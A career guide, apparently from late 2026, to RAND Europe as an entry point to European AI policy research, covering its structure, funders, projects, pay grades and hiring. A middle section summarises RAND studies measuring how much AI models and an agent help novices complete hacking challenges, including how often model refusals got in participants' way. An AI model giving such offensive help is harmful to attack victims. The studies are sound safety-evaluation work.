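# Working at RAND Europe as a way into European AI policy research

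## What RAND Europe is and who pays for its AI research

RAND Europe is the European arm of RAND, an American not-for-profit research institute. It does policy research for governments, EU institutions, foundations and some companies, on subjects including defence, health, education and new technology. It has offices in Cambridge, Brussels and The Hague. In recent years it has hired researchers, including junior ones, to work on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), so it is one place to start a career in European AI policy research.

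Three public bodies are possible clients for RAND Europe and also compete with it for AI policy researchers. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) is the British ministry responsible for AI policy. The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of DSIT, studies and tests advanced AI.

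### Three legal entities and an American parent

RAND is a tax-exempt corporation funded by contracts, grants and gifts. It also runs a graduate school of public policy. Its European arm began in 1992 as the European-American Center for Policy Analysis, in a suite of rooms at Delft University of Technology, and became RAND Europe five years later, as the organisation recalled on its thirtieth anniversary. RAND Europe then bought a transport economics consultancy in The Hague that had a small office in Cambridge. That office grew so much that RAND Europe consolidated its operations there in 2006. It opened its Brussels office two years later to serve clients in the EU institutions.

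RAND Europe now consists of three legal entities, all headed by Hans Pung. RAND Europe (UK) CIC, in Cambridge, is a community interest company, a British legal form for companies that pursue a public benefit. RAND Europe (EU) AISBL, in Brussels, is an international non-profit association under Belgian law. Stichting RAND Europe NL, in The Hague, is a Dutch foundation. According to RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* for the year to September 2025, RAND controls the British company, which controls the other two.

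Because of Brexit, RAND Europe turned its Brussels office into a Belgian association after the 2016 referendum so that it could keep working for clients inside the EU, while the Cambridge company continued to serve British ones. RAND Europe is also listed in the EU's Transparency Register, under number 774162031607-78. The register's *Guidelines* describe it as a public database of interest representatives, which include anyone whose activities aim to influence EU policy, legislation or decision-making. That can include a research institute that briefs officials as well as a trade association.

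### Size and income

The British company files group accounts. The 2024 figures below come from Endole's *Rand Europe Community Interest Company*, and the 2025 figures come from CompanyTrack's *RAND EUROPE COMMUNITY INTEREST COMPANY*. Both services republish company filings. The 2023 figures follow from the yearly changes that Endole reports.

| Year to 30 September | Turnover | Employees | Net assets |
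|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £13.6m | 139 | −£3.1m |
| 2024 | £16.3m | 171 | £2.8m |
| 2025 | £18.6m | 189 | £3.3m |

In September 2023, the group owed about £3 million more than it owned. A month later it issued new shares worth £6.27 million. RAND is the only shareholder, so it evidently closed the gap, either with cash or by turning a loan into shares. That support and the growth since (turnover rose 14% in the latest year) offer some reassurance to anyone worried about job security at RAND Europe. RAND Europe remains a small part of RAND. Its turnover is about $24 million, roughly a twentieth of RAND's 2025 revenue, which *How We're Funded* puts at $469.7 million, excluding subcontracts and research that RAND initiates itself.

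RAND Europe's accounts give 189 employees in September 2025, but the rounded staff numbers it gives elsewhere are less precise. Its figure of about 170 in November 2024 is consistent with the accounts, while its later job adverts give either about 180 or about 200. In December 2025, *Research Assistant* gave 180 and *Senior Research Analyst/Research Analyst (Frontier AI policy)* gave 200. *Research Data Scientist* (2026) gave 200 on 13 April 2026, *Senior Research Analyst* (2026) gave 180 eight days later, and *Senior Research Analyst / Research Leader* (2026) gave 200 in June. The recruiters probably paste in different standard paragraphs. RAND Europe's *Research Staff* page listed 142 names in July 2026.

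The project counts differ more. RAND Europe put the number at "over 200" a year in its adverts from December 2025 to April 2026, but at "over 100" in the footer of its *Frontiers of Technology Hub* page, dated 2026. One figure may include projects that carry over from earlier years. The projects are small on either count, with the average one bringing in less than £190,000 a year (less than £95,000 on the higher count). Turnover per employee is about £98,000, so the average project pays for one or two people for a year. Researchers at an organisation with projects this small will usually work on several at once.

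### Where the AI researchers sit

Most of RAND Europe's work is not about AI. The projects it listed in November 2026 included guidance for mental health services on radicalisation and an analysis of survey data on British veterans. Most of its AI policy posts are in a research group called Science and Emerging Technology (SET), which had 30 researchers in both December 2025 and February 2026, based on its adverts. They don't all work on AI, because SET has three workstreams: research and innovation policy, emerging technology policy, and energy and environment policy. Some of the researchers who study AI also work on other subjects. Alec Ross, a senior analyst, works on neurotechnology and engineering biology as well as AI risk in critical national infrastructure, according to his RAND biography.

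The Frontiers of Technology Hub cuts across this structure. RAND Europe uses it to bring together and publish work on AI, biotechnology and quantum technology, and to hold roundtables and conferences. It looks more like a shared agenda than a department with its own staff. Sana Zakaria leads it, according to *Dr Sana Zakaria*, a biography from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP). She also oversees European staff of a RAND technology centre run mainly from the United States.

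Outside SET, RAND Europe has large teams in defence and health, where AI can come up in studies of other subjects. It set up a centre for health services research with the University of Cambridge in 2010. The defence side seems to be being reorganised. Ruth Harris directs a defence and security group of more than 40 researchers in Delphi Forum's *Programming Partner*, a conference biography. In a later Delphi Forum biography, she is executive director for national security and data science, with around 100. By June 2026 RAND Europe was advertising defence posts in a department of "Defence, Security and Justice". Zakaria's 2026 title, director of emerging technology and resilience, doesn't match the name SET either, so an applicant may well find the same team under a new name.

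The frontier AI team also has colleagues in the United States, at the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). CAST belongs to RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division, and Sella Nevo directs it. Its staff study how to secure AI systems against theft and attack, how much computing power and electricity frontier AI needs, how AI could help someone misuse biotechnology, and how governments could respond. CAST and METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, also run Canary, a project that assesses the risks of frontier AI. In February, RAND Europe (2026) advertised for someone to lead its European frontier AI work and described close collaboration with CAST as a key feature of the role. The new leader would plan, set goals and raise funds with the senior staff of both organisations.

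In November 2024, RAND Europe was recruiting AI policy analysts together with the Technology and Security Policy Center, which spanned RAND Europe and RAND's American offices. CAST has since replaced that centre, so older job adverts use a different name. RAND describes CAST as building on both the Technology and Security Policy Center and the Meselson Center, which worked on biological threats. This is why CAST's agenda includes biology, such as the early detection of new pathogens.

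### How a client commissions a study

Most of what RAND does is commissioned research, in which a client pays for a study and a contract sets the question, budget and deadline. A public client, such as a ministry or a Commission department, usually starts by issuing a tender, a notice of what it wants to find out, in what form and by when. Research institutes, universities and consultancies then write competing proposals, and the client chooses among them, typically on quality and price. Income from successful bids has to cover the cost of the losing ones. Writing proposals is part of a researcher's job. In the 2024 advert, RAND Europe expected even its analysts to help find potential clients and assist with "business-winning activities".

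The winner signs a contract. According to RAND's accounts, its contracts specify the work, its stages or timeline, and when the client gets the final report. RAND treats the completed study as a single obligation in its accounting. If it expects to lose money on a contract, it must record the whole loss immediately, which gives project leaders a good reason to keep a study to its original scope. The researchers carry out the interviews, literature reviews, workshops or modelling they proposed, and report to the client along the way. RAND reviews the report before publication. RAND Europe has a Quality Assurance team and is certified under ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management.

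Some contracts are small, and some do not involve a study. RAND Europe's Cambridge company is the supplier for a forum in Brussels on economic security and frontier technology, at £45,000 before VAT, according to a notice on the British government's procurement site, Find a Tender (2025). Businesses and non-profits can also fund work without a public tender. Through RAND Europe's Partners Network, they can commission a published paper, or support a research project or a whole centre.

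RAND's accountants class most contracts as exchanges, in which the client receives a study for its money, but they generally class foundation grants as closer to gifts, because the funder gets nothing of matching value in return. The funder can still limit RAND's discretion over how to spend the grant, or keep the right to take the money back if RAND misses a condition. Within those limits, researchers have far more say over the research question than they would under a contract. RAND says it uses philanthropy for questions that may be "too big, too complex, or too new" for its clients.

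Contributions to RAND as a whole rose from $32.7 million in the 2024 financial year to $96.7 million in 2025, while income from exchange contracts fell from $353.1 million to $335.0 million. The rise in contributions is partly due to timing, because RAND records a multi-year pledge in the year the donor makes it. In September 2025, one donor accounted for about 68% of the contributions RAND had yet to collect.

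### Who pays for the AI work

Donors support much of CAST's research, which CAST's researchers initiate themselves. The donors RAND lists for the division that includes CAST are, among others, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), the foundation Good Ventures, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and three organisations that advise donors or pool their money (Longview, Founders Pledge and Effektiv Spenden).

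A few of the gifts are on record. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* reports that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $6 million in August 2024 to spend at the discretion of RAND's president, Jason Matheny, who allocated it to CAST's predecessor. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records a further $2.5 million in May 2025, which Matheny divided among several programmes, including a training scheme in technology policy and a research fund on emerging technology and security. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, a copy of the funder's grant record, lists $10 million over three years for Canary, granted in September 2025.

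On paper, these terms leave RAND a lot of freedom, especially those of the first two gifts, but the donor has already chosen the field. Open Philanthropy made the $6 million gift on the advice of its AI governance team, under a programme on potential risks from advanced AI. A centre that relies on such donors has good reason to study AI-assisted bioweapons or the theft of frontier models, and less reason to study topics such as how welfare offices use algorithms. Researchers who share the donors' priorities will hardly notice the constraint, but others may have more luck with contract work, since other clients can commission research on other topics.

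RAND Europe's parent, RAND, also relies on government money, with US federal agencies supplying about 71% of its revenue in 2025, based on the breakdown in *How We're Funded*. This is awkward for a European team whose subjects include Europe's position in the geopolitics of AI, because officials in Brussels may reasonably wonder how freely it can criticise the US government. Company money is a smaller worry for RAND as a whole, because the private sector provided $2.9 million, well under 1% of its revenue. But Microsoft and Salesforce are among the Frontiers of Technology Hub's recent clients, so it is worth checking who paid for a particular report.

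The funders of the European frontier AI team are harder to identify. RAND publishes the names of clients and donors whose projects or support came to at least $100,000 in the 2025 financial year, but doesn't match them to teams. The list includes DSIT and four Commission departments (defence industry and space, employment, home affairs, and research). AISI is not listed separately. The Commission's department for communications networks, content and technology, which houses the EU AI Office, is not listed either, although the Hub counts that department among its recent clients. RAND Europe has been able to take charitable gifts only since about 2022, when it received its first.

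The best clue to who pays for the team's work is RAND Europe's February 2026 advert for a new team leader. RAND Europe wanted the leader to bring in project funding "when warranted", from foundations and from UK and EU public bodies, and it mentioned a strong fundraising record and enthusiastic funders. This suggests that the team already has donor money and adds contracts when they suit its agenda. If so, its researchers have more freedom to choose their questions than most of their colleagues in Cambridge, but depend more on a few donors staying interested. It would be worth asking at interview which funding pays for the post, and for how long.

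## The case for RAND Europe: AI research that governments use

RAND makes its case to AI researchers in its job adverts. RAND Europe's *Research Leader*, a job site's copy of the advert for a new head of the European frontier AI team, describes CAST as well connected in European governments and the US government, with plenty of technical experts and enthusiastic funders. CAST can also do classified work and take commissions directly from governments, and RAND says it has "a track record of real impact". Another RAND advert, copied in ClearanceJobs' *AI evaluations research scientist*, adds that the White House and the EU and UK governments have used RAND's research, and that former staff have moved to the EU AI Office and AISI.

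RAND wrote all of this to fill vacancies, and much of it describes American colleagues. Outside praise is not much more helpful. In *Now is a great time to get a career in AI policy*, Peter Wildeford recommended RAND's AI jobs in both the United States and Europe, but his praise for its credibility and policy impact is close to RAND's own wording. He also presented classified work as an attraction of the teams that study computing power and US policy.

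Classified work probably matters less in Europe. RAND Europe told UK-based applicants for the team leader job that being able to get a British security clearance would be an advantage but was not required. A new analyst will probably do mostly unclassified research.

### A contract from the AI Security Institute

AISI is worried about the risks as advanced AI spreads into critical national infrastructure, such as energy, water and telecoms. For example, staff might rely on wrong outputs, or attackers might exploit weaknesses in the AI and cause serious failures. AISI has set up a Societal Resilience team to monitor where organisations deploy frontier AI and give the government risk assessments.

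In late 2025, DSIT sought outside researchers to develop methods that government departments and regulators could use to identify, monitor and prepare for these risks. It chose RAND Europe as the only supplier, for £348,959, according to Contracts Finder (2026), the British government's database of contracts. Bids closed on 5 December, DSIT made the award on 19 December, and the work was due to run from 5 January to 6 July 2026.

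DSIT bought the work through a dynamic purchasing system, a list of approved suppliers from which a department can buy directly or after a short competition. That helps explain how quickly the project began. RAND Europe had 17 days, over Christmas, between winning the contract and starting work, so it must have had suitable people available or been able to free them quickly, which a small think tank would struggle to do.

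The contract is large for RAND Europe. It lasted only six months but is worth nearly twice what an average project brings in per year, even using the higher of the two averages. At RAND Europe's usual turnover per employee, it would pay for six or seven people over that time. A newcomer on a project like this would work in a team, with a government body waiting for the result.

It's less clear what AISI received. RAND Europe still listed the project as under way in August 2026, more than a month after its planned end date, and described it as developing "a practical framework" for monitoring how AI adoption may affect the resilience of infrastructure. RAND Europe named no finished framework or report, and Contracts Finder records no extension. The project may have run late, or RAND Europe may have delivered the work to AISI and left an old description on its website. AISI might also prefer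 to keep an account of weak points in British infrastructure private, in which case the researchers would have little to show a future employer.

On 26 June, ten days before the contract was due to end, RAND and techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, held a half-day conference on AI assurance in infrastructure. Assurance means checking that a system works as it should and giving others evidence of it. According to techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (2026), the panels covered how infrastructure operators use AI now and who is responsible when it fails, and the discussion would feed into a techUK white paper. Shyam Krishna, a research leader in SET, was one of the speakers. techUK doesn't connect the event to the AISI contract, though the two overlap in subject and timing.

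### Testing whether AI helps hackers

AISI also commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps people with limited skills to carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 participants, run from September 2025 to January 2026. Half attempted a set of hacking challenges with leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI. The difference between the two groups' results is the "uplift" from AI.

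The uplift was small. Almost nobody finished the harder challenges, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background. But most of the estimates were statistically insignificant, so chance could explain them. The models' safeguards also hindered participants. Half of those with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-ups.

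A month after RAND published the trial, some of the same researchers published *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). They gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs itself, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, whereas the people in the trial had eight hours and rarely solved the harder ones. The researchers gave the agent simple instructions with no real security expertise and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

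This doesn't cleanly measure how much the models had improved, because the trial tested people using chatbots and the follow-up tested an agent working nearly alone. The challenges also had no defenders. Sperisen and colleagues note that AI may be helping real defenders too, and want future tests to include people who can detect an attack and respond. Still, novices can now hand the whole task to an agent, so the follow-up is probably the better guide to the current risk.

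RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026, but the agents in the follow-up were already available in April, so the trial's main result was out of date as a guide to current AI before the public could read it (AISI may well have seen it earlier). This matters for anyone considering this kind of work, because large trials with human participants are slow and AI is moving fast. RAND deserves credit for updating the result within a month. It names no client for the follow-up, which suggests that its researchers can sometimes act without waiting for a new commission.

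It's hard to tell how much of this research RAND did in Europe. AISI gave its commission to RAND, and the summaries don't break the work down by office, but RAND Europe lists the follow-up among its technology hub's publications.

### Rehearsing an AI crisis with senior officials

The best evidence of RAND Europe's access to European governments is a set of three table-top exercises, structured discussions in which officials play decision-makers in an invented crisis. RAND Europe developed them with AISI and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and ran them in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that 15 to 20 senior officials took part in each session, or 45 to 60 in all.

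The officials played cabinet members. In the first of two turns, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company would mean admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. In the second, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards. It was open-weight, meaning anyone could download and run it, so the government could no longer solve the problem by pressuring FlowGPT's developer.

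Participants spent much of their time arguing about whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. They wanted governments to agree in advance on what would trigger an emergency response, and to review how exposed national infrastructure and government systems were to AI-enabled attacks. They also wanted governments to be able to test models themselves, because in the exercise they had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. They found international cooperation necessary but too slow to negotiate during the crisis. They preferred giving specific advice to the people and organisations most at risk over issuing a general public alert.

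Some of these conclusions follow from how the organisers wrote the scenario. If the only information about a model comes from its developer, officials will naturally ask for another source. That conclusion also suits AISI, one of the organisers, which already does independent testing for the British government. The argument over what counts as a crisis is more informative because it exposed a gap in the officials' own plans. RAND Europe may also owe some of its access to AISI, since an invitation that comes partly from another government's AI institute probably carries more weight than one from a research institute alone.

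The first author, Afek Shamir, holds the rank of analyst, which is encouraging for a junior researcher. According to CSaP's *Afek Shamir*, he works with CAST and the Frontiers of Technology Hub, and previously worked on the EU AI Act at a think tank in Brussels. RAND's *Afek Shamir — Publications* lists five items from 2025 and 2026, including one on how middle powers could use public procurement to govern AI. He may be unusual, but his record shows an analyst can publish under his own name and work directly with senior officials.

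### A report on Europe and artificial general intelligence

Shamir also co-wrote RAND Europe's most ambitious AI report, *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), published in December 2025. The report examines how Europe should prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. CAST wrote it with the Centre for Future Generations, a non-profit, and only three of the 11 authors list a RAND affiliation. No government commissioned the report, and CAST's share of the funding came from RAND's operating income and donors.

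The authors reviewed about 300 sources between July and November 2025. To judge when AGI might arrive, they compared expert surveys, forecasting platforms and quantitative models. They then looked for a bottleneck in computing power, data or algorithms that would make rapid progress implausible, and found no sign of a sharp slowdown before 2030. They concluded that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, but treated this as a scenario for planning, not a precise forecast.

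They then assessed three aspects of Europe's preparedness: how well governments understand frontier AI, how strong Europe's position in the industry is, and whether its policies are adequate. They concluded that Europe fell short on all three. European models were 6 to 12 months behind American and Chinese ones, and Europe had about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with about 75% in the United States. EU start-ups attracted 6% of global venture funding for AI. They thought geopolitics would make it hard for Europe to use the leverage it does have, such as the Dutch company ASML's monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips.

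Their main recommendation is that the President of the European Commission ask for an AGI Preparedness Report, led by a well-known political figure and with the authority of Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. They argue that Europe could lose a lot either by investing too early or by failing to secure access to important AI, and that the decisions involve many institutions. This is a sensible way to get attention for a subject that no single department is responsible for, but it leaves the hardest choices to whoever writes the new report.

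The method has limits too. Negele and colleagues chose sources by relevance and credibility rather than by a fixed rule. The core review covers only publications in English, a drawback in a study of how well European governments understand AI. It also stops in November 2025, so its account of what AI can do is now a year old.

### Work for the EU and work about the EU

The AGI report is addressed to the Commission, but the Commission didn't ask for it. Much of RAND Europe's AI work about the EU isn't for an EU client, so it's easy to confuse a report's audience with its client.

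The European Parliament commissioned RAND Europe to study whether AI could reduce people's exposure to dangerous conditions at work and create better jobs. In *Improving Working Conditions Using Artificial Intelligence*, Deshpande, Picken and colleagues (2021) reviewed the literature, interviewed people, examined existing policies and recommended areas for EU action. The Parliament published the study in June 2021, well before ChatGPT came out, so it is weak evidence of RAND Europe's current standing in Brussels on frontier AI.

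More recent commissioned studies are harder to identify. RAND Europe lists two European Commission departments and the European Parliament as recent clients of its technology hub, but doesn't say which studies it did for them. Negele and colleagues also list several EU agencies as RAND Europe clients, including the cybersecurity agency ENISA and the border agency Frontex, but don't say whether that work was about AI. The EU AI Office gave its AI safety contracts to other organisations.

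RAND Europe has done other work that no EU institution ordered. In July 2025, Shamir and Negele (2025) answered a public call for evidence on a planned law about computing capacity for AI. Their paper, *RAND Europe's Response to the EU Cloud and AI Development Act*, assessed the Commission's objectives and recommended a strategy for AI computing in Europe. RAND files it under "testimony", which usually suggests an invitation to speak, but it was a written submission to an open consultation. The Commission has since proposed the law, which a Council of the EU document cites as COM(2026) 502. That doesn't show that RAND Europe influenced it, because the Commission was already planning the law when it asked for evidence.

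RAND Europe also organises events with other non-profits. *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* describes a workshop it held with the Nuclear Threat Initiative alongside the 2025 AI summit in Paris. About 25 experts from government, industry and research institutions discussed how AI could increase biological risks and which limits and safeguards might help. Events like this are useful for meeting people, even if nobody acts on the conclusions.

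RAND's work on Europe can also have an American purpose. Giambertoni (2026), in *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, assesses which forms of AI cooperation with the EU would most benefit US strategic interests. She calls Europe's scepticism about depending on the United States legitimate, and attributes much of the burden usually blamed on the AI Act to other rules. But someone who wants to help the EU decide what is good for Europe should check whether a project is meant to serve the EU or the United States.

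### Most of the AI projects are about adoption

Judging by its project list, RAND Europe's AI researchers work on more than the cyberattacks and AGI covered in the studies so far. Of the 30 projects it listed from August to November 2026, eight clearly involve AI.

| Subject | What RAND Europe is studying | Client |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Effects of AI adoption on resilience | AISI |
| Health | AI that helps direct patients to the right NHS service | Not named |
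| Research | How British researchers use AI | UK Metascience Unit |
| Supply chains | Hidden dependencies and unclear responsibilities | Not named |
| Security services | How AI, biometrics and drones change the way security services are managed | Not named |
| International cooperation | Joint British and Dutch work on AI in life sciences, food and farming | Not named |
| Strategic stability | Effects of adversarial attacks involving AI | Probably the UK Foreign Office |
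| Public services | AI methods for detecting trust and distrust | Not named |

Five of the eight, including the AISI project, are about what happens when organisations start using AI. Judging by RAND Europe's short descriptions, none is about regulating general-purpose models or keeping control of very capable ones. The list covers only a few months, and the exercises and cyber studies came out just before that period. Even so, an analyst doing commissioned research in Cambridge should expect a lot of work on AI adoption. An earlier example is *The use of AI in the UK food system*, RAND Europe's study for the Food Standards Agency.

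Some of this work is closer to government decisions than the frontier research is. RAND Europe's *AI in research* describes the first national survey of how British researchers use AI. The UK Metascience Unit commissioned and funded the survey, which covers what helps or hinders adoption and how policy could support responsible use. RAND Europe prepared it with a literature review, a workshop and a pilot. Three of the eight people on the project are analysts, so a junior researcher might do this sort of work. The government had already promised the survey in its AI for Science Strategy, so RAND Europe is carrying out existing policy, and the results could shape later policy.

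### Has any of this changed a policy?

There is good evidence that governments want RAND Europe's AI research. British public bodies pay for it, and senior officials in three other countries took part in the exercises. But there seems to be no public evidence that any of these studies changed a law, a budget or a government decision. RAND's summaries describe findings and recommendations, and in its adverts RAND claims influence without naming a study or the policy it affected.

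RAND Europe told applicants for the job of leading its frontier AI team that they should "cause policy improvements rather than just outputs". In practice, that means briefing officials and following up after publication, which leaves few public traces. Officials rarely say which report influenced them, and they may already have favoured what it recommended. Most of the studies are also less than a year old.

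The infrastructure contract offers one of the better chances of finding clear evidence that governments use RAND Europe's research. AISI paid for a method that departments and regulators could use, so if the work succeeds, a regulator should eventually be using RAND Europe's method to monitor AI risks. There would be similar evidence for the exercises if Germany, the Netherlands or France set thresholds for declaring an AI emergency and credited the exercises.

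## Jobs, pay and entry requirements at RAND Europe

RAND Europe has four main research grades: research assistant, research analyst, senior research analyst and research leader. Its staff page also lists a few other titles, such as junior analyst. The table gives the latest starting salary in Cambridge for each grade.

| Grade | Starting salary | Date of advert | Research group |
|---|---|---|---|
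| Research assistant | £28,000 | Winter 2025–26 | SET |
| Research analyst | £33,000 | April 2026 | Health and care |
| Senior research analyst | £41,000 | July 2026 | SET (energy and environment) |
| Research leader | £53,000 | July 2026 | Defence, security and justice |

None of these was a frontier AI post. In December 2025, RAND Europe offered frontier AI analysts at least £30,000 and senior analysts at least £40,000. SET has since raised its starting salary for senior analysts by £1,000, so a senior frontier AI post would probably now start at £41,000.

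Pay for new AI analysts is harder to estimate. The £33,000 figure comes from RAND Europe's *Research Analyst* (2026), an advert for a health post that required a doctorate. But RAND Europe offered data scientists the same salary that month and asked only for a postgraduate degree or equivalent experience. That suggests pay has risen generally, though data scientists may earn more than policy analysts.

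RAND Europe gave no salary for the job of leading its frontier AI team. One job site listed £60,000 to £90,000 with its copy of the advert, but that range isn't in RAND Europe's own text and is probably the site's estimate. The £53,000 that RAND Europe (2026) offered for a research leader job in defence is a safer guide to the minimum.

These are all starting salaries, and RAND Europe often says it can pay more for experience. Staff in Cambridge also get an 8% employer pension contribution, private medical insurance, income protection and 33 days' holiday, including public holidays. Even so, £28,000 is low for a job that normally requires a master's degree and is based in an expensive city.

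### What people do at each grade

Research assistants at RAND Europe support other people's projects by reviewing literature, helping with and transcribing interviews, analysing data, taking minutes, proofreading, and drafting parts of reports under supervision. They need a master's, a doctorate or equivalent experience, but only a basic knowledge of research methods. This is the easiest grade to enter without a record in policy research.

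Analysts have more responsibility for the research itself. RAND Europe's *Research Analyst*, an advert for a job in SET that closed in January 2025, lists collecting and analysing data, writing reports, dealing with clients and helping to keep work on time and within budget. RAND Europe asked for a postgraduate degree or equivalent, and ideally some years of work experience. In the health group, analysts also manage small and medium-sized projects with support, so they may run a project fairly early.

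Senior analysts spend much of their time managing. For a SET post in spring 2026, RAND Europe wanted someone who had run projects to a budget, managed people and delivered evaluations for public or philanthropic clients. An academic with good publications but no experience of client work might therefore have to start in a more junior job.

Research leaders are responsible for a portfolio of projects. RAND Europe wanted its frontier AI leader to do research as well as choose the team's projects, hire and mentor staff, and oversee budgets. It asked for a master's or doctorate, substantial experience in AI governance, and experience advising or working with decision-makers. It would consider exceptional candidates with a lower degree and enough experience.

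### Frontier AI posts and general technology posts

The frontier AI posts are more technical. In December 2025, RAND Europe wanted analysts to develop threat models, which set out who might use an AI system to cause harm and how. The analysts would also help design and run evaluations, or tests of what AI systems can do, and explain the results to policymakers. Applicants needed experience of applying computational methods to policy questions. Skills in Python, R or machine-learning tools such as PyTorch were desirable.

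The job had been less technical a year earlier. In November 2024, RAND Europe was recruiting frontier AI analysts to work on subjects including the EU AI Act, AI policy in member states and the security of AI companies' data centres. It accepted degrees in law or public policy as well as computer science, and treated experience with AI evaluations as a bonus, so a lawyer or political scientist would have been a more obvious candidate then. The two adverts may describe different jobs in the same team, since the earlier one favoured Belgium and the later one was for Cambridge.

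Applicants need not take every requirement literally. In December 2025, RAND Europe invited people who fell slightly short of its criteria to apply, and it had made a similar invitation in 2024. Someone who knows the policy area well and has done one solid data project could reasonably apply.

The general emerging-technology posts cover AI alongside biotechnology, quantum technology and virtual reality. They require mixed-methods research, which combines interviews, workshops and literature reviews with surveys or statistics. RAND Europe also wanted a senior analyst or research leader in this area to have experience of winning and delivering technology policy projects, but it didn't ask for programming.

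These general posts are probably the more common way into RAND Europe's commissioned AI work, since so many of those projects are about how organisations adopt AI. Alec Ross, the senior analyst who studies AI in infrastructure, has a doctorate in politics and a first degree in history, according to RAND. His methods include expert interviews, scenario exercises and surveys. These posts are less suitable for someone who only wants to study AI, because the next project may well be about something else.

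Programmers can also work in the Data Science Lab, which supports all of RAND Europe's research groups. Its data scientists must write clean, reproducible code in Python or R, and experience with language models or AI evaluations is an advantage. They also build tools for internal departments such as finance and HR, so the job is a good way to develop technical skills but a less direct route into AI policy.

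### Winning work becomes part of the job

RAND Europe involves even its most junior researchers in bidding. Research assistants read calls for tender to work out what a proposal must contain, and gather the administrative documents. Analysts help write the proposals. Senior analysts share responsibility for income. In July 2026, RAND Europe (2026) expected a senior analyst in SET to help the group meet its "target revenues and sales".

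Most projects are small and have a fixed end date, so someone has to find the next one before the current one finishes. Clients also want evidence that a bidder has done similar work, and senior researchers have the track record and contacts to provide it.

The leader of the frontier AI team also has a sales role, even though donors appear to support the team. RAND Europe wanted someone with "sales presentation skills" who could build an "order book of business" with possible funders and collaborators and spot commercial opportunities quickly, and it promised help with fundraising. The defence research leader's job is more openly commercial and includes leading bids and contributing to revenue targets.

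Some proposal writing is useful training for a junior researcher, because a good proposal requires a clear question, a workable method and a realistic budget. But promotion at RAND Europe doesn't lead to more uninterrupted research, so people who dislike selling their work may enjoy the analyst grade more than the grades above it.

### Offices, visas and security checks

Researchers in SET normally have to be in the office at least one day a week. This makes it possible to live in London and work for the Cambridge office, though a newcomer might learn more by going in more often. The attendance rule isn't the same everywhere, and the defence research leader had to go in only twice a month. SET researchers also travel to see clients, mostly in London and Brussels.

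Most openings are in Cambridge, but frontier AI staff have had some choice of location. In 2024, RAND Europe preferred its new analysts to live in Belgium but also accepted people living in Britain or the Netherlands. The 2026 team leader could work from any of the three offices.

Salaries on the continent are close to those in Cambridge, judging by jobs in other subjects. RAND Europe offered a senior analyst in Brussels €46,500 in 2025. In June 2026, it offered at least €47,000 to a senior defence analyst and €60,000 to a research leader in The Hague, with a 9% pension contribution and 24 days' holiday plus public holidays.

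The frontier AI adverts don't mention visa sponsorship. In 2024, RAND Europe required analysts to live in one of its three countries or be willing to move, but didn't say whether it would sponsor a work permit. Since Brexit, British citizens generally need permission to work in Brussels, and EU citizens who move to Cambridge generally need permission to work there. Britain's Skilled Worker visa also has a minimum salary, which a research assistant on £28,000 may not meet. Anyone who needs a visa should ask about sponsorship before applying.

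Security requirements depend on the post. In 2024, RAND Europe told frontier AI analysts that they would have to pass background checks "in line with government criteria" before starting. Such checks are not necessarily a security clearance, which gives access to classified material. The senior defence post in The Hague required applicants to be eligible for Dutch and NATO clearance where the work needed it.

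### How RAND Europe selects people

Applicants usually send a CV and a cover letter. Those applying for the 2024 frontier AI analyst roles also had to answer screening questions. RAND Europe assessed applications for those roles, and for the health analyst post in 2026, as they arrived, so it is worth applying well before the deadline. Applicants who hear nothing within 30 days of the deadline can generally assume they were unsuccessful.

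Interviews seem to vary a lot. In Glassdoor's *Entrevista para Analyst* (2024), a page of anonymous reviews, one candidate describes five interviews in Cambridge in 2023, including a presentation and a final interview about values. The process took three months, and the candidate was rejected for being too specialised. Another candidate, who posted in December 2025, had two interviews in Brussels, the second including a task on the subject of the job, and turned down an offer.

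Two anonymous accounts can't show what is typical, and neither candidate names the research group. RAND Europe may have shortened its process since 2023, or its offices may have different processes. Either way, the Brussels interview question about how the candidate would prioritise work for several clients at once is worth preparing for.

### How often posts open

RAND Europe has few vacancies at any one time. JobGrid's *Rand Europe* listed four openings in May 2026, all in Cambridge, with one each in SET, health, data science and operations. The SET job was for a senior analyst to evaluate research and innovation policy, so there was no frontier AI post.

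RAND Europe had many more openings the previous winter, when it was recruiting several research assistants for SET, frontier AI analysts at two grades and the frontier AI team leader. The job site Qureos listed another senior analyst post that closed on 4 January 2026. A year earlier, RAND Europe advertised for frontier AI analysts in November, and two general SET adverts, one of them for emerging technology, closed on 5 January 2025.

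The careers page is worth checking in November and December, although two winters are too few to establish an annual cycle. Adverts can close quickly. A research analyst post in the Netherlands, which RAND Europe (2026) published on 19 August, was open for just 12 days. That post covered research and innovation, and the SET post in July covered energy and the environment, so neither was a substitute for a frontier AI job.

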